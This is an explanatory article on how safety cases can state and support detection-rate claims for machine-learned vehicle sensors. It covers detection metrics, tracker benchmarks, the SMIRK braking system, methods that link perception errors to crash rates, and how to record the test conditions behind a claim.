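# What a safety case can claim about a machine-learned sensor, and the environmental conditions that support the claim

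## What a safety case says about a machine-learned sensor

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. The developers write it, and a regulator or whoever else is responsible for the risk reads it before deciding whether the system may operate. Safety cases are common in British defence work, and newer standards for autonomous products, such as UL 4600, expect something similar. A safety case is harder to write for a vehicle, robot or industrial plant that perceives its surroundings with machine learning (ML), because the developers have to state how well the learned sensor performs and defend the figure.

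A safety case usually consists of claims, arguments and evidence. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe these in a report by the safety consultancy Adelard for Dstl, the UK Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. A claim is a statement about the system that can be true or false. Evidence consists of facts, such as test reports and measurements, and the argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. The top claim, that the system is acceptably safe, is too vague to test, so the writers break it into narrower claims until evidence can directly support or refute each one. A claim that nobody justifies stays in the document as an assumption.

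Suppose a small drone must not take off in poor light. The claim is that the drone will not start when the light falls below 200 lux. The evidence is a bench report showing that a photocell wired to the motor switch blocked the start in all 500 trials below that level. The argument is that the unit on the bench is the same model as the one on the drone, that nothing else can close the switch, and that the trials covered the temperatures in which the drone will fly. A reviewer can see which parts of the case to challenge. Mud on the photocell makes it read dark in daylight, which is inconvenient but not dangerous. A floodlight shining on it at night is worse, because the photocell then reads bright while the rest of the field is dark.

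### Why the claim is a rate and not a proof

The photocell's task can be specified in one line, but no such specification exists for a camera that has to find traffic lights or pedestrians. An ML sensor is a physical sensor, here the camera, together with the learned software that turns its signal into detections. The software is usually a neural network that takes in an image and returns boxes around parts of it, each with a label such as "pedestrian". Developers train the network instead of programming a description of a pedestrian into it. The training procedure adjusts millions or even billions of numerical weights until the network's output on a large collection of example images comes close to the right answers. Developers hope that a network that works on the training examples will work on all similar ones, but Bloomfield and Rushby, in their technical report *Assurance of AI Systems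 From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), find no strong method that guarantees it.

A mathematical proof would need an exact statement of what is to be proved. For a pedestrian detector, that statement would have to say which arrangements of pixel values show a pedestrian, including one in the rain, one half hidden by a van and one carrying a ladder. Developers use machine learning for these tasks because they cannot write such a specification. It is also hard to trace a requirement to anything more specific than the whole network or a broad set of training data. Formal methods, which prove properties of software mathematically, work on small networks, but *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) points out that they do not scale to networks of the size that perception needs.

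A classifier that labels one image correctly can still mislabel a nearly identical one. Researchers have changed a classifier's answer by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. They have also caused a classifier to misread a real traffic sign by putting small stickers on it.

Bloomfield and colleagues accept that even a simple, precise requirement may be impossible to guarantee completely when the component is a learned one. They recommend that developers define a threshold of acceptability as clearly as possible and justify any shortfall. The developers can then claim, with a level of confidence based on the evidence, that the sensor detects at least a given share of objects in specified conditions. The share allows for the sensor sometimes failing, and the confidence level reflects that testers have seen only a sample of what the sensor will encounter.

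### Counting right and wrong detections

Suppose testers show a sensor 1,000 images, 100 of which contain a traffic light, and record whether the sensor reports one in each. The counts below are invented.

| | Sensor reports a light | Sensor reports none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light in the image | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| No light in the image | 30 (false positives) | 870 (true negatives) | 900 |

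A false negative is a failure to detect something that is there, and a false positive is a detection of something that is not. The detection rate, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of real objects that the sensor detects, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of its detections that are real, here 90 out of 120, or 75%. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 96% here (960 out of 1,000), but it is almost useless because a sensor that never reported anything would score 90%.

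Whether a false positive or a false negative does more harm depends on what the sensor is meant to detect. A false negative can kill when the sensor is checking for a vehicle in the path, but a false positive is the dangerous error when it is checking that the road is clear for a turn. A safety case therefore has to treat the two errors separately, because a single combined figure doesn't show how often the more dangerous one occurs.

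The counts also depend on the score threshold. A detector gives each detection a score between 0 and 1, and the software discards those below a threshold chosen by the developers. Raising the threshold removes doubtful detections, including some that are real. In the example, a higher threshold might leave 76 true positives and 4 false positives. The detection rate would drop to 76% and precision would rise to 95%, with the same network and the same images. Quoting the 90% detection rate from the first threshold alongside the 95% precision from the second would describe performance that the detector doesn't achieve at either threshold. Bloomfield and colleagues observe that claims in a safety case concern a specific detector at a particular threshold.

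Images are also a poor unit for measuring safety. A car approaching a traffic light takes dozens of pictures of it, but safety depends on whether the car recognises the light in time to stop. Safety engineers use the term "demand" for an occasion when a component has to respond correctly, so each approach to a light is one demand. The Adelard report lists converting benchmark figures into failures per demand as a separate technical problem.

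### The detector's score and the tester's confidence

Papers on object detection often call the score that the network gives a single detection "confidence". This makes it easy to confuse the score with statistical confidence, which is a serious mistake because statistical confidence applies to a claim about the sensor and comes from tests of the sensor.

A detector's score may mean little by itself. YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a fast detector that appears in several of the studies behind the Adelard report, is an example. Its designers intended the score to be the probability that the box contains an object multiplied by the degree to which the box overlaps the object's true outline. A score of 0.5 could therefore mean that the box is drawn perfectly but has only an even chance of containing an object, or that it certainly contains an object but fits badly. The network learns to produce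 the score in the same training that teaches it to detect, so the score can be wrong in the same places as the detection. Other learned scores are not probabilities at all, and a change in the training settings can shift their whole scale.

Confidence in the statistical sense is different. If the 100 traffic lights in the table are a fair random sample of those the vehicle will meet, then 90 detections give about 95% confidence that the true detection rate is above 83%. With 900 detections out of 1,000 lights, the observed rate is still 90%, but there is now about 95% confidence that the true rate is above 88%. Once the threshold is fixed, this calculation doesn't use the detector's scores. Even if a detector gives every box it draws a score of 0.99, testers who have tried it on only ten lights can have very little confidence in its detection rate.

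### Three published claims

Worked examples of such claims are rare, which gives three of them in the Adelard report some value. The report offers templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, with a transport vehicle on fairly well-kept ground and a surveillance drone in mind, and a short table in it lists claims that its authors thought plausible for the sensors of the day. In paraphrase:

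- In the Brazilian city of Vitória, the sensor correctly recognises 95 of every 100 traffic lights; the confidence in this is 60%.
- Of the pedestrians who stay in view for a second or longer, the tracking system finds 80%.
- False positive traffic lights fall by 80% once a guard that uses GPS checks the detections.

The Vitória claim is the most complete, since it has a rate, a confidence and a place. The place stands in for the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions of location, weather, light, traffic and speed in which the system is designed to work. Two companion claims are that the vehicle drives itself only within Vitória and that its maps and GPS information are up to date. Naming a city still describes the environment only thinly, because it leaves out night, rain and low sun. According to a footnote in the paper, the study behind the claim gave no detailed account of its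 test conditions. The 60% confidence also means that the detection rate is only a little more likely than not to be as high as stated.

The pedestrian claim is closer to a demand because it counts people over time instead of counting images. It does not specify a place or a confidence level. Its one-second limit matters a lot. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in that time, and a child who steps out between parked cars may be in view for less than a second, in which case the claim does not cover them. The authors note that the effect of this limit depends heavily on the vehicle's speed.

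A guard is a separate, usually simpler check that rejects or overrides the ML sensor's output, or limits when the system may use it. The photocell on the drone would be a guard if the drone also carried a learned camera system. A GPS guard can compare the vehicle's position with a map of known traffic lights and reject a detection where the map shows no light. In the invented table, an 80% cut would reduce false positives from 30 to 6 and raise precision from 75% to about 94%, provided that the guard rejected no real lights. The published claim does not mention false negatives, though this kind of guard would reject a correct detection of temporary lights at roadworks. The claim also gives a reduction without a starting figure, so a reader cannot tell how many false positives remain.

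Bloomfield and colleagues call their examples "rather speculative". They wrote them to show what might be feasible with the evidence then available, and to expose the gap between the figures a safety case needs and those research papers report. The strength of each claim depends on a different detail: how often the tracker must find a pedestrian for that pedestrian to count as identified, how many lights the Vitória tests covered, and whether anybody counted false positives with and without the GPS guard. The detectors date from 2016 to 2019, so the percentages are useful for reasoning about claims but don't show what sensors can do now.

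### How much credit the learned part deserves

Even if the Vitória claim were certain, the sensor would fail to recognise one traffic light in twenty. Bloomfield and Rushby use "weak" for assurance that can support a failure rate of around one in a thousand and "strong" for one in a billion, the order of magnitude that aviation requires for catastrophic failures per hour of flight. Ignoring the difference between failures per hour and failures per demand, the sensor's failure rate is fifty times the weak level. A vehicle's safety cannot depend on such a sensor alone, but people disagree about how much credit the safety case should give it as one part among others.

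Bloomfield, first author on the Adelard report, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI argue for giving it as little as possible. Their position, which they call the dependability perspective, starts from the limits of testing. If a system has run for some number of hours without a failure, and nothing else is known about it, it has about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Supporting a claim of one failure in a billion hours would therefore take about a billion hours of testing, or some 115,000 years. Aircraft makers avoid this problem because they understand their designs. They examine requirements, specifications and code until they have good reason to think that few or no faults remain, and a feasible amount of testing can then provide the remaining evidence.

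Nobody understands the workings of a trained network in the detail this approach needs. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore surround the network with guards that engineers can build and check by conventional means. A guard only has to check the circumstances that actually arise and step in when something is wrong, rather than show that the learned part behaves well in every possible circumstance. In their clearest example, learned software flies an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can detect when the aircraft is about to leave, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back.

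Bloomfield and Rushby call the opposing view the trustworthiness perspective. Its proponents seek assurance for the learned component itself, through careful training, fine-tuning, built-in restrictions and automated examination. A developer would first identify the hazards, then assemble training data that cover all of them in sufficient quantity and quality, and then claim credit for the resulting network. Bloomfield and Rushby criticize this approach and invite others to make the fuller case for it. They object that its practitioners often fail to assess realistically how much harm a failure could do and how much confidence its prevention would require. They still count the work as good practice, and they treat the two perspectives as ends of a spectrum of how much credit a safety case takes for the learned component.

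The aircraft's guard needs only a position, but a guard for a self-driving car also needs the positions of other road users, so it has to perceive them. If it relies on the car's own learned perception, it inherits the errors. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle. Its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the system kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and it never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same tracking would not have identified her as a crossing pedestrian and braked.

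The alternative is to give the guard its own simple sensor, such as a radar that triggers the emergency brake. Conventional engineering can assure such a system, at least for a narrow task like preventing forward collisions on a motorway. But it reacts late and harshly, sometimes brakes unnecessarily, and addresses only one of many dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a classification of American road accidents with 37 categories. A guard that detects more dangers, and detects them sooner, needs machine learning. Someone must then assess how far to trust a learned component, which is the task the dependability perspective was meant to avoid.

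Bloomfield and Rushby propose putting a second learned system between the main one and the emergency brake. Suppose the main system takes an object in the road for a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The radar, which cannot tell a box from a boulder, would trigger the emergency brake at the last moment. A separate learned system, trained only to detect that something is there, could move the car into the next lane well before then. The safety argument still rests on the brake. The second system has to support only the smaller claim that the brake will seldom have to act, and for that claim Bloomfield and Rushby are willing to rely on a component they cannot fully assure.

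## Choosing what counts as a detection

A safety case needs a figure for how often the learned sensor works, however little credit it gives the sensor. Developers usually start from a benchmark score, and these scores mostly count detections in images. To turn one into a claim about demands, developers have to choose the unit they count, decide when a detection is correct, set the confidence threshold, and identify which errors can hurt somebody.

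The same results can give very different detection rates, depending on the unit counted. Suppose a pedestrian is in view for four seconds as a car approaches, and the camera takes 25 images a second. The detector misses the pedestrian in the first 60 images and finds them in the last 40. The detection rate is 40% per image but 100% per pedestrian, if one detection is enough. If the car had to start braking within two seconds, the first detection, after 2.4 seconds, came too late and the sensor failed the demand.

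### How well the box has to fit

Detectors draw boxes, so testers need a rule for when a box is close enough to the real object. Most use intersection over union (IoU), the area the drawn box and the true box share divided by the total area the two cover together. It is 1 when the boxes coincide and 0 when they do not overlap. Testers commonly accept a box with an IoU of at least 0.5.

A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a third of its width has an IoU of 0.5. So does a correctly centred box that is 41% too wide and 41% too tall. For a car deciding whether to brake, the oversized box is probably harmless, but the sideways error could show a pedestrian who is stepping off the kerb as still on the pavement. IoU is the same for both errors, and it doesn't account for how far away the person is. Bloomfield and colleagues note that it is also difficult to train people to tell an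 IoU of 0.3 from one of 0.7.

A poorly fitting detection box can still lead to the right braking decision. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) show two examples from SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system they built to run in a driving simulator. The detector's boxes had IoUs of 0.3 and 0.4, so both counted as false positives. But each image contained a pedestrian, and braking would have been right if that pedestrian had been on a collision course.

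In an error analysis by Hoiem and colleagues, which Bloomfield and colleagues summarise, most false detections of people were badly placed or duplicate boxes around real people. Confusion with the background accounted for at most a third of false positives in any category. Whether a wrong label should count as an error depends on how the system uses the label. An emergency brake can treat a cyclist and a pedestrian alike, so its developers could merge the two categories before counting errors. Software that predicts where the person will go next has to distinguish them, as the changing labels before the Uber crash showed.

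### Average precision and the single threshold

Research papers often report average precision instead of the detection rate at one threshold. To calculate it, testers lower the score threshold step by step, record precision and recall at each step, and plot one against the other. Average precision is the area under the curve. On COCO, a large public collection of labelled photographs, testers repeat this for ten IoU limits between 0.5 and 0.95 and average the results over the limits and the object categories to get the mean average precision (mAP). In early 2021 the best detector on COCO's public list had an mAP of 0.588 but an average precision of 0.766 at the single IoU limit of 0.5, because the higher limits require boxes to fit more closely.

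Neither figure can support a claim about a sensor in use, as two hypothetical detectors show. Detector A finds 80% of pedestrians with no false detections, but it can't find the rest at any threshold. Detector B can find every pedestrian, but one in five of its detections is false at every threshold. Both have an average precision of 0.8. A vehicle that must detect 95% of pedestrians can use only B, and a vehicle that tolerates at most one false detection in twenty can use only A. Developers can't tell from the average which of the two they have, and the average includes thresholds at which nobody would run the vehicle.

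The same thing happens with SMIRK, a real detector that runs at a score threshold of 0.448. For simulated children more than 80 metres away, Borg and colleagues measured an average precision of 0.942, but at that threshold SMIRK found the child in only 76% of the images. They did not design SMIRK for that distance, but reading the average precision as a detection rate would still overstate it by 18 percentage points. Average precision is useful for choosing between detectors, but the claim needs recall and precision at the chosen threshold, both measured in the same test.

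### Where the 80% of pedestrians comes from

The Adelard claim is that a tracking system identifies 80% of pedestrians in view for at least a second. A tracker links the detections in successive images into one path per person. The evidence comes from a benchmark that *MOT16* (Milan, Leal-Taixé and colleagues, 2016) introduced. The benchmark is a set of videos in which annotators marked every pedestrian according to a consistent protocol. The test videos contain 759 tracks, most of them presumably of people, and 182,326 boxes.

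On these videos, a tracker named Person of Interest "mostly tracked" 41% of people, meaning that it followed them for more than 80% of their time in view. It "mostly lost" 19%, following them for less than 20% of that time. The other 40% fell in between. Bloomfield and colleagues do not explain how they got their 80% figure, but it appears to be 100% minus the 19% mostly lost, rounded down.

If so, "identifies" is far too strong a word. A person counts towards the remaining 81% even if the tracker followed them for only a little over a fifth of their time in view. In the four-second approach, a tracker that picks up the pedestrian for only the last 0.9 seconds has followed them for 22% of the time, so they do not count as mostly lost. When tracking begins, a car travelling at 50 km/h is about 12 metres away, and it needs about 14 metres to stop under hard braking on a dry road. If the claim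 had required the tracker to follow people for most of their time in view, the figure from the same test would have been 41%.

The benchmark figure doesn't support the one-second condition either. The Adelard report describes the tracker's result as covering "20 consecutive frames", but the benchmark's limit is 20% of each person's time in view. The average track has 240 boxes, which is nearly ten seconds at 25 images a second. Nobody separately counted the people who were in view for at least a second.

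Sampling error lowers the figure a little further. If the 759 tracks were an independent random sample, the observed 81% would give 95% confidence that the true share is above about 79%, just short of the claim. But the tracks are not independent, because they all come from seven videos, the half of MOT16's 14 that is used for testing (*Tracking the Trackers*, 2017). People in the same video share the camera and the light, and often a crowd that hides them from view. *Multi-Person Tracking by Multicut and Deep Matching* (2016) describes two crowded test videos, two with irregular camera motion, and one from a bus turning at a junction. Seven difficult videos are a sensible way to compare trackers, but they are a poor sample of the streets where a particular vehicle will drive.

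The score also depends on the labels and on the detector that feeds the tracker. *MOTChallenge* (Dendorfer, Ošep and colleagues, 2020) describes a later release, MOT17, which keeps the MOT16 videos but labels them more precisely. A tracker's score could therefore change without any change to the tracker or the videos. Person of Interest used its own detector. For two other trackers, which used the detections supplied with the benchmark, 37% and 40% of the tracks were mostly lost. A claim about tracking therefore has to name the detector as well as the tracker.

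### Misses that last

Many arguments for trackers rely on the sensor having another chance, a fraction of a second later, to detect a pedestrian it missed in one image. The benefit is large if misses are independent of one another, but the MOT16 results suggest that they are not.

Another tracker in the comparison, Lifted Multicut and Person Re-identification (LMPR), had a recall of 0.756, so it missed 24.4% of the boxes. Suppose a person is in view for 25 images and LMPR has an independent 0.756 chance of detecting them in each one. They are tracked for under 20% of the time if LMPR detects them in four images or fewer. The probability of that is the sum of C(25, k) × 0.756^k × 0.244^(25−k) for k from 0 to 4, or about 6 in 10 billion. LMPR actually lost 21.9% of the tracks.

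That is close to the 24.4% of boxes that it missed, roughly what one would expect if it missed the same people nearly all the time. Bloomfield and colleagues noticed the similarity and doubted any gain claimed from detecting an object across several images. The similarity is probably because a person who is small in the picture, half hidden or oddly dressed in one image is usually still so in the next. Some people were missed in only some of the images, since LMPR mostly tracked 46.9% of the tracks and partly tracked another 31%. Some causes also matter less as a vehicle approaches and the person grows larger in the picture, but unfamiliar clothing remains a problem, and the detector may miss that pedestrian throughout the approach.

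Accounting for persistence even changes which tracker looks better. LMPR has better recall than Person of Interest because it missed fewer boxes (44,564 against 45,605). But LMPR lost more people, with 21.9% of tracks lost against 19.0%, a difference of about 22 out of 759 tracks.

### Requirements by distance, sequence and false alarm

SMIRK is an example of how developers can write these choices into requirements. Borg and colleagues published its code and a complete safety case for the learned component. In a simulated car, a radar detects an object ahead and calculates the time to collision. If that is under four seconds, a YOLO detector searches the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network then checks whether the image resembles the training data, and the system brakes only if it does. The environment is deliberately easy. The car drives on a rural single-lane road in clear daylight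 at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian.

The requirements start from two hazards, a missed pedestrian and "ghost braking", in which the car brakes hard for something that is not a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues judged that a driver can often still brake for a pedestrian the system missed, but can do nothing about ghost braking. Their limit for false positives is much stricter than their limit for misses, but they did not derive either from this judgement and credit earlier work as the inspiration for both. They count false positives per image because an object detector's true negatives, which include every empty patch of road, cannot be counted.

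The table gives the results on verification images that the developers of the detector had not used. The check is the second network.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
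| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The percentages for correct detections and misses are shares of all the images, including some with no pedestrian. The system with the check detected about 98% of the pedestrians within 80 metres.

The limit on sequences is the most useful one for a safety case because it deals directly with misses that last. It requires that in 99% of five-image sequences, which cover half a second at ten images a second, the detector misses the pedestrian in no more than one image. In the results, Borg and colleagues compare the 2.3% with a limit of 3% and conclude that the system passes, but the system with the check fails the requirement as they wrote it.

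The detector alone has too many false positives, so SMIRK needs the check. But the check also rejects real pedestrians, raising the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. In the published breakdown by type of pedestrian, 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses are of one figure, a male road worker. The developers had trained the networks on two men and a woman in ordinary clothes, and the check apparently rejected the worker as unfamiliar. He should appear in about a third of the close images. If so, the check alone made the system miss him in almost 9% of the close images that show him, more than the 7% allowed overall. The system therefore works worst for the person most likely to be standing in the road, which the average miss rate of 3.2% does not show.

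Borg and colleagues also ran 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, which come closest to counting demands. The system braked in all 25, so the sensor worked every time, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two encounters where the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. The 202,712 pedestrian images used for verification come from only 1,848 simulated walks, about 110 images for each, so treating each image as a separate demand would overstate the evidence about a hundredfold.

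These results all come from a simulator with eight human figures, and the car stood still while Borg and colleagues collected the images. The objects that SMIRK had to ignore were plain shapes such as cubes and pyramids, and Borg and colleagues single out these negative examples as a particular weakness of simulated data. A false positive rate of 0.015% against pyramids is weak evidence of how SMIRK would respond to dogs, road signs or shadows.

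### Working back from the crash

Borg and colleagues took the 93% limit for SMIRK from an example in earlier published guidance, then tested whether it was feasible. A borrowed figure may be reasonable, but nothing connects it to how often the car would hit someone. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) criticise the Adelard report for the same gap. The report gives an example claim about crashes per million miles and another about the share of images in which a detector finds a traffic light, but no argument that leads from one to the other.

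Their own method starts with a driving situation in which wrong behaviour by the vehicle would cause a crash. They then work out which sequences of perception errors would produce that behaviour, and they name the situation and the sequences together a hazardous misperception pattern. For each pattern they limit the crash rate with a product of three terms:

crash rate ≤ (how often the situation arises) × (how often a dangerous sequence of errors occurs in it) × (how often such a sequence ends in a crash)

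Only the middle term depends on the sensor. Salay and colleagues split it further by conditions that make perception harder, such as rain or a crowded scene, and measure the detector's errors in each. Errors that cannot contribute to the hazard do not count, such as missing a car in a side street when the danger is the car ahead.

Salay and colleagues use the example of a stopped car in the road. The automated vehicle drives at up to 40 km/h and detects objects with a laser scanner (LiDAR) ten times a second. It will stop safely unless something interrupts its braking. They calculate from physics and simulation that the shortest dangerous interruption lasts 0.48 seconds, which they count as five images. The tracker keeps a car in its model of the scene until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so a crash takes at least 14 misses. The longest approach has 55 images.

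They then tested the detector on images with a car ahead. It missed the car in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary scenes and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. Allowing for sampling error, they took 6.7% and 11.0% as upper limits. At those rates, if misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more misses in 55 images is about 1 in 87,000 for ordinary scenes and 1 in 500 for crowded ones. Weighted by how common each kind of scene is, these give an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 approaches. Crowded scenes make up only about 4% of the total but contribute almost nine-tenths of this figure, because the allowance for sampling error was large with so few crowded images. The detector's measured miss rate was no higher in those scenes, so more test images might reduce the figure without any change to the detector.

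Salay and colleagues assume a stopped car every 500 metres and treat every dangerous sequence as a crash. These assumptions give a limit of one crash in about 5,000 kilometres, or some 320 per million miles. Bloomfield and colleagues quote rates of between two and five per million miles for conventional cars in the United States. The assumptions are pessimistic, so the true rate could be much lower, but the limit is far too weak as a safety claim.

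The assumption that misses are independent errs in the other direction. Salay and colleagues concede that it fails for unusual cars, where a detector that misses once is likely to go on missing. Suppose the detector never recognises one kind of car, which makes up one in a thousand stopped cars. The miss rate per image rises by only about 0.1 percentage points, which a test of 1,500 images would not reveal. Yet the vehicle fails on at least one approach in a thousand, ten times the calculated limit. Salay and colleagues propose separate calculations for typical and unusual cars. For the unusual ones, the developers would have to count whole approaches, because a rate per image does not measure how long the misses last.

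The pedestrian claim can be rewritten in the same way. At 50 km/h, a car that needs half a second to react and 14 metres to brake must locate the pedestrian from at least 21 metres away. With a small margin, the claim might be: "On at least 99% of approaches at up to 50 km/h to a pedestrian in the car's path who has been in clear view from 40 metres, the tracker locates the pedestrian to within 50 cm by the time the car is 25 metres away and keeps the track until the danger has passed." The 99% is only an example, and a real target would depend on how often such approaches occur and how many crashes the whole system may cause. The claim would also name the detector, the tracker and the score threshold.

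Testers would record one success or failure for each approach, however many images it contained. They couldn't get this count from MOT16 scores, because those scores don't account for the distance to an approaching vehicle. The claim doesn't cover a child who steps out between parked cars, so that case needs a separate claim, probably with a lower speed. False alarms also need their own claim. Ghost braking can happen when no pedestrian is near, so there is no approach to count, and the developers would instead state a limit on false alarms per hour or per kilometre driven.

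## Describing the environment in which the claim holds

The rewritten pedestrian claim specifies a speed, a distance and a clear view, but not the light, the weather or the pedestrian's clothes. Any of these can change the detection rate a great deal, just as the road surface can change a car's braking distance. A safety case that quotes the rate without describing the environment is therefore incomplete.

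### One detector in three places

In the study behind the Vitória claim, for example, Possatti, Guidolini and colleagues trained a YOLO detector to find traffic lights and tell red from green for their university's self-driving car (*Traffic Light Recognition Using Deep Learning and Prior Maps for Autonomous Cars*, 2019). Their training images came from two public collections, one recorded in eleven German cities and the other in California. They tested the detector on separate images from both collections and on images from Vitória, a city not represented in the training data.

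| Test images | Labelled lights | Recall, threshold 0.2 | Precision, threshold 0.2 | Recall, threshold 0.5 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 23,550 | 91.1% | 80.9% | 86.5% | 85.6% |
| California | 18,020 | 62.5% | 62.8% | 54.8% | 50.6% |
| Vitória | 5,002 | 62.3% | 60.9% | 57.2% | 55.2% |

At the lower threshold, the same network missed one light in eleven in Germany and about three in eight in the other two places. A developer who assumed the German detection rate would hold in Vitória would have overstated the rate there by 29 percentage points.

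The detector did no better in California than in Vitória, Brazil, even though its training data included 37,810 labelled lights from California. Possatti and colleagues also validated the model on the Californian test images, which would tend to raise its score on them. Something other than a new country must have lowered the Californian score, and it may have lowered the Brazilian one too, so the drop in Brazil may not be due to unfamiliar streets.

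The camera is one candidate. The Californian and Brazilian images come from the same model of stereo camera, while the German ones come from a different source with a higher resolution. Possatti and colleagues cropped the German images, then shrank both the German and Brazilian ones to 640 by 480 pixels. They suspect that the detector handles small lights badly. Two cameras of the same model can also produce different pictures. Possatti and colleagues report a horizontal field of view of 66 degrees for their camera in Vitória. *Traffic Light Recognition using Convolutional Neural Networks*, a survey by Pavlitska, Lambing and colleagues (2023), gives about 43 degrees for the Californian recordings. If both figures are right, a light at a given distance fills about 1.65 times as much of the picture's width in California as in Vitória.

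In the shrunken Vitória images, a signal one metre tall is about five pixels high at 100 metres. If the detector places its box two pixels too low, the IoU falls to 3/7 (0.43), and a correct detection counts as both a miss and a false positive. The score for small objects is therefore sensitive to errors that would hardly affect the car.

Darkness is another possible explanation, because some of the Californian recordings were made at night. It could not explain the result in Vitória if all the images there show daylight, but the paper does not establish that they do. The Californian images are also not impossibly difficult for detectors, since Pavlitska and colleagues list four others with a mean average precision between 66% and 92% on that collection, although the researchers may have divided or labelled the data differently.

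Pavlitska and colleagues point out that signal design varies by country. This could have made the Brazilian lights harder to recognise for a detector that had learned from Californian ones.

Differences in labelling could affect measured recall as much as any condition in the street. Possatti and colleagues removed several kinds of traffic light from the German dataset, including lights for pedestrians and cyclists, lights that were off and lights facing away from the car, which left about 78,000 of some 232,000 labels. If the annotators in California and Vitória marked faint or distant lights that the German labels omit, measured recall would be lower in those places even if the detector worked equally well everywhere.

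The German collection shows how much a change in labelling could affect measured recall. Pavlitska and colleagues list 40,979 images for both its 2018 and 2021 releases, but the number of labels rose from 232,039 to 292,245. If the images are the same, a detector that finds 91% of the original lights and none of the added ones would make the same detections on both releases, but its recall would fall from 91% to 72%.

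The three sets of images differ in at least four ways, so nobody can tell from these results how much each difference contributed. Testers could measure each effect by changing one thing at a time. They could score the Californian day and night images separately, relabel a sample from all three places under one set of rules, compare recall for lights of the same size in pixels, and drive both cameras down the same street to isolate the effect of the camera. Possatti and colleagues did not need to do this because they wanted to show that a detector and a map could work together. A developer who wants to apply a detection rate from one city to another needs to either run these tests or measure the rate again there.

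### What "in Vitória" covers

The 62% recall is measured on boxes in images, while the published 95% claim is about traffic lights that the system "correctly identifies". The complete system also uses a map to select the lights that apply to the car's lane. The claim has to name the right environment before anyone calculates how much confidence the tests give in the 95% figure.

Possatti and colleagues tested the complete system on a single road, Dante Michelini avenue. They recorded ten runs, using five to build the maps and the other five for testing. They chose the avenue because its four forks are awkward. At each fork, three lanes go straight on and two turn left, with separate lights that the camera can usually see at the same time. One test run follows the whole avenue and the other four each cover a stretch of it, so the tests cover much of the road twice.

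The paper does not report the date, time of day or weather for any run, so all five test runs might have taken place on one clear afternoon, with the sun in nearly the same position. It excludes rain, snow and night images from its scope, and it does not identify the streets where the 5,002 labelled lights stand.

A claim that holds "in Vitória" covers every signalled junction in the city, at any hour and in any weather. The tests support at most a claim about the mapped lanes of one avenue. Even limiting that claim to daytime and dry weather would be a guess, although the team could probably still recover the hour of each run from the GPS data in the recordings. If the developers narrow the claim to those lanes, they must also narrow its companion claim, from the vehicle driving itself only within the city to it driving itself only on those lanes.

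Alternatively, the developers could keep the claim about the whole city and collect evidence that matches it. They could list all the signalled junctions the vehicle may use, draw a random sample, and visit each sampled junction at hours drawn from the planned timetable. An avenue chosen for its difficult forks may be harder than the rest of the city in that respect but easier in others, such as having fewer trees in front of the signals. With a random sample, the developers don't have to guess what those differences are.

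### A record of test conditions

Testers have to write down the conditions during the test, because many are impossible to recover later. The table lists what a record for a road vehicle should contain and what Possatti and colleagues report for the runs on the avenue.

| Item | What to record | Reported for the Vitória runs |
|---|---|---|
| Place and route | Streets, lanes, direction, and each signal or crossing on the way | Avenue, lanes and stretches |
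| Date and hour | Start and end of each run in local time | No |
| Light | Lux at the object, street lighting, headlight setting, height and direction of the sun relative to the camera | No; night out of scope |
| Rain and snow | Millimetres per hour, and whether water is on the lens or windscreen | No; rain and snow out of scope |
| Visibility | Distance in metres, and the cause, such as fog, spray or dust | No |
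| Road surface | Dry, wet, icy or reflective | No |
| Object | Type, true size, size in pixels, distance, share hidden, and clothing or signal design | Distance, from 100 metres inwards |
| Speed | Speed of the vehicle and of the object | No, but partly calculable |
| Sensor | Model, lens, resolution, exposure, mounting height and angle, cleanliness | Model, field of view, resolution, position on the roof |
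| Software | Version of the network, training data, image scaling, score threshold | Yes; code and trained model published |
| Labelling rules | Smallest object labelled, treatment of hidden or doubtful objects, IoU limit | IoU limit; yellow counted as red |

The speed can be calculated because Possatti and colleagues report how long the system took to read each set of lights correctly after the car came within 100 metres, and how far away the car then was. In one run at a threshold of 0.5, the car covered 39 metres in 4.5 seconds, which is 31 km/h. Two other approaches give 32 and 41 km/h. The same figures show why distance belongs in the record. At a threshold of 0.2, the system first read the lights correctly at 94 metres or more in four of the five approaches in the shorter runs, and at 84 metres in the fifth. At 0.5, it first read them correctly at about 60 metres in two of the approaches.

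The description of the environment also needs a rule for hidden objects. A truck passed in front of a traffic light during one test run, and the annotators did not mark the light as hidden. The system correctly reported that it could not read the signal, but the comparison with the labels counted this as an error. Another team might have excluded those images and reported a lower error rate from the same recording.

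Entries should be measurements where possible, such as "2 mm of rain per hour" rather than "light rain", which testers interpret differently. The sun's position relative to the camera can be calculated from the place, date, time and direction of travel. An invented entry might read: "Run 7, northbound middle lane, 14 March, 17:10 to 17:22. Sun 10 degrees above the horizon and 15 degrees left of the camera's axis. No rain for six hours, road dry, visibility over 2 km. Windscreen cleaned at 16:30. Detector version 3.2, threshold 0.2." A reviewer who later suspects that low sun caused missed detections can compare this run with others.

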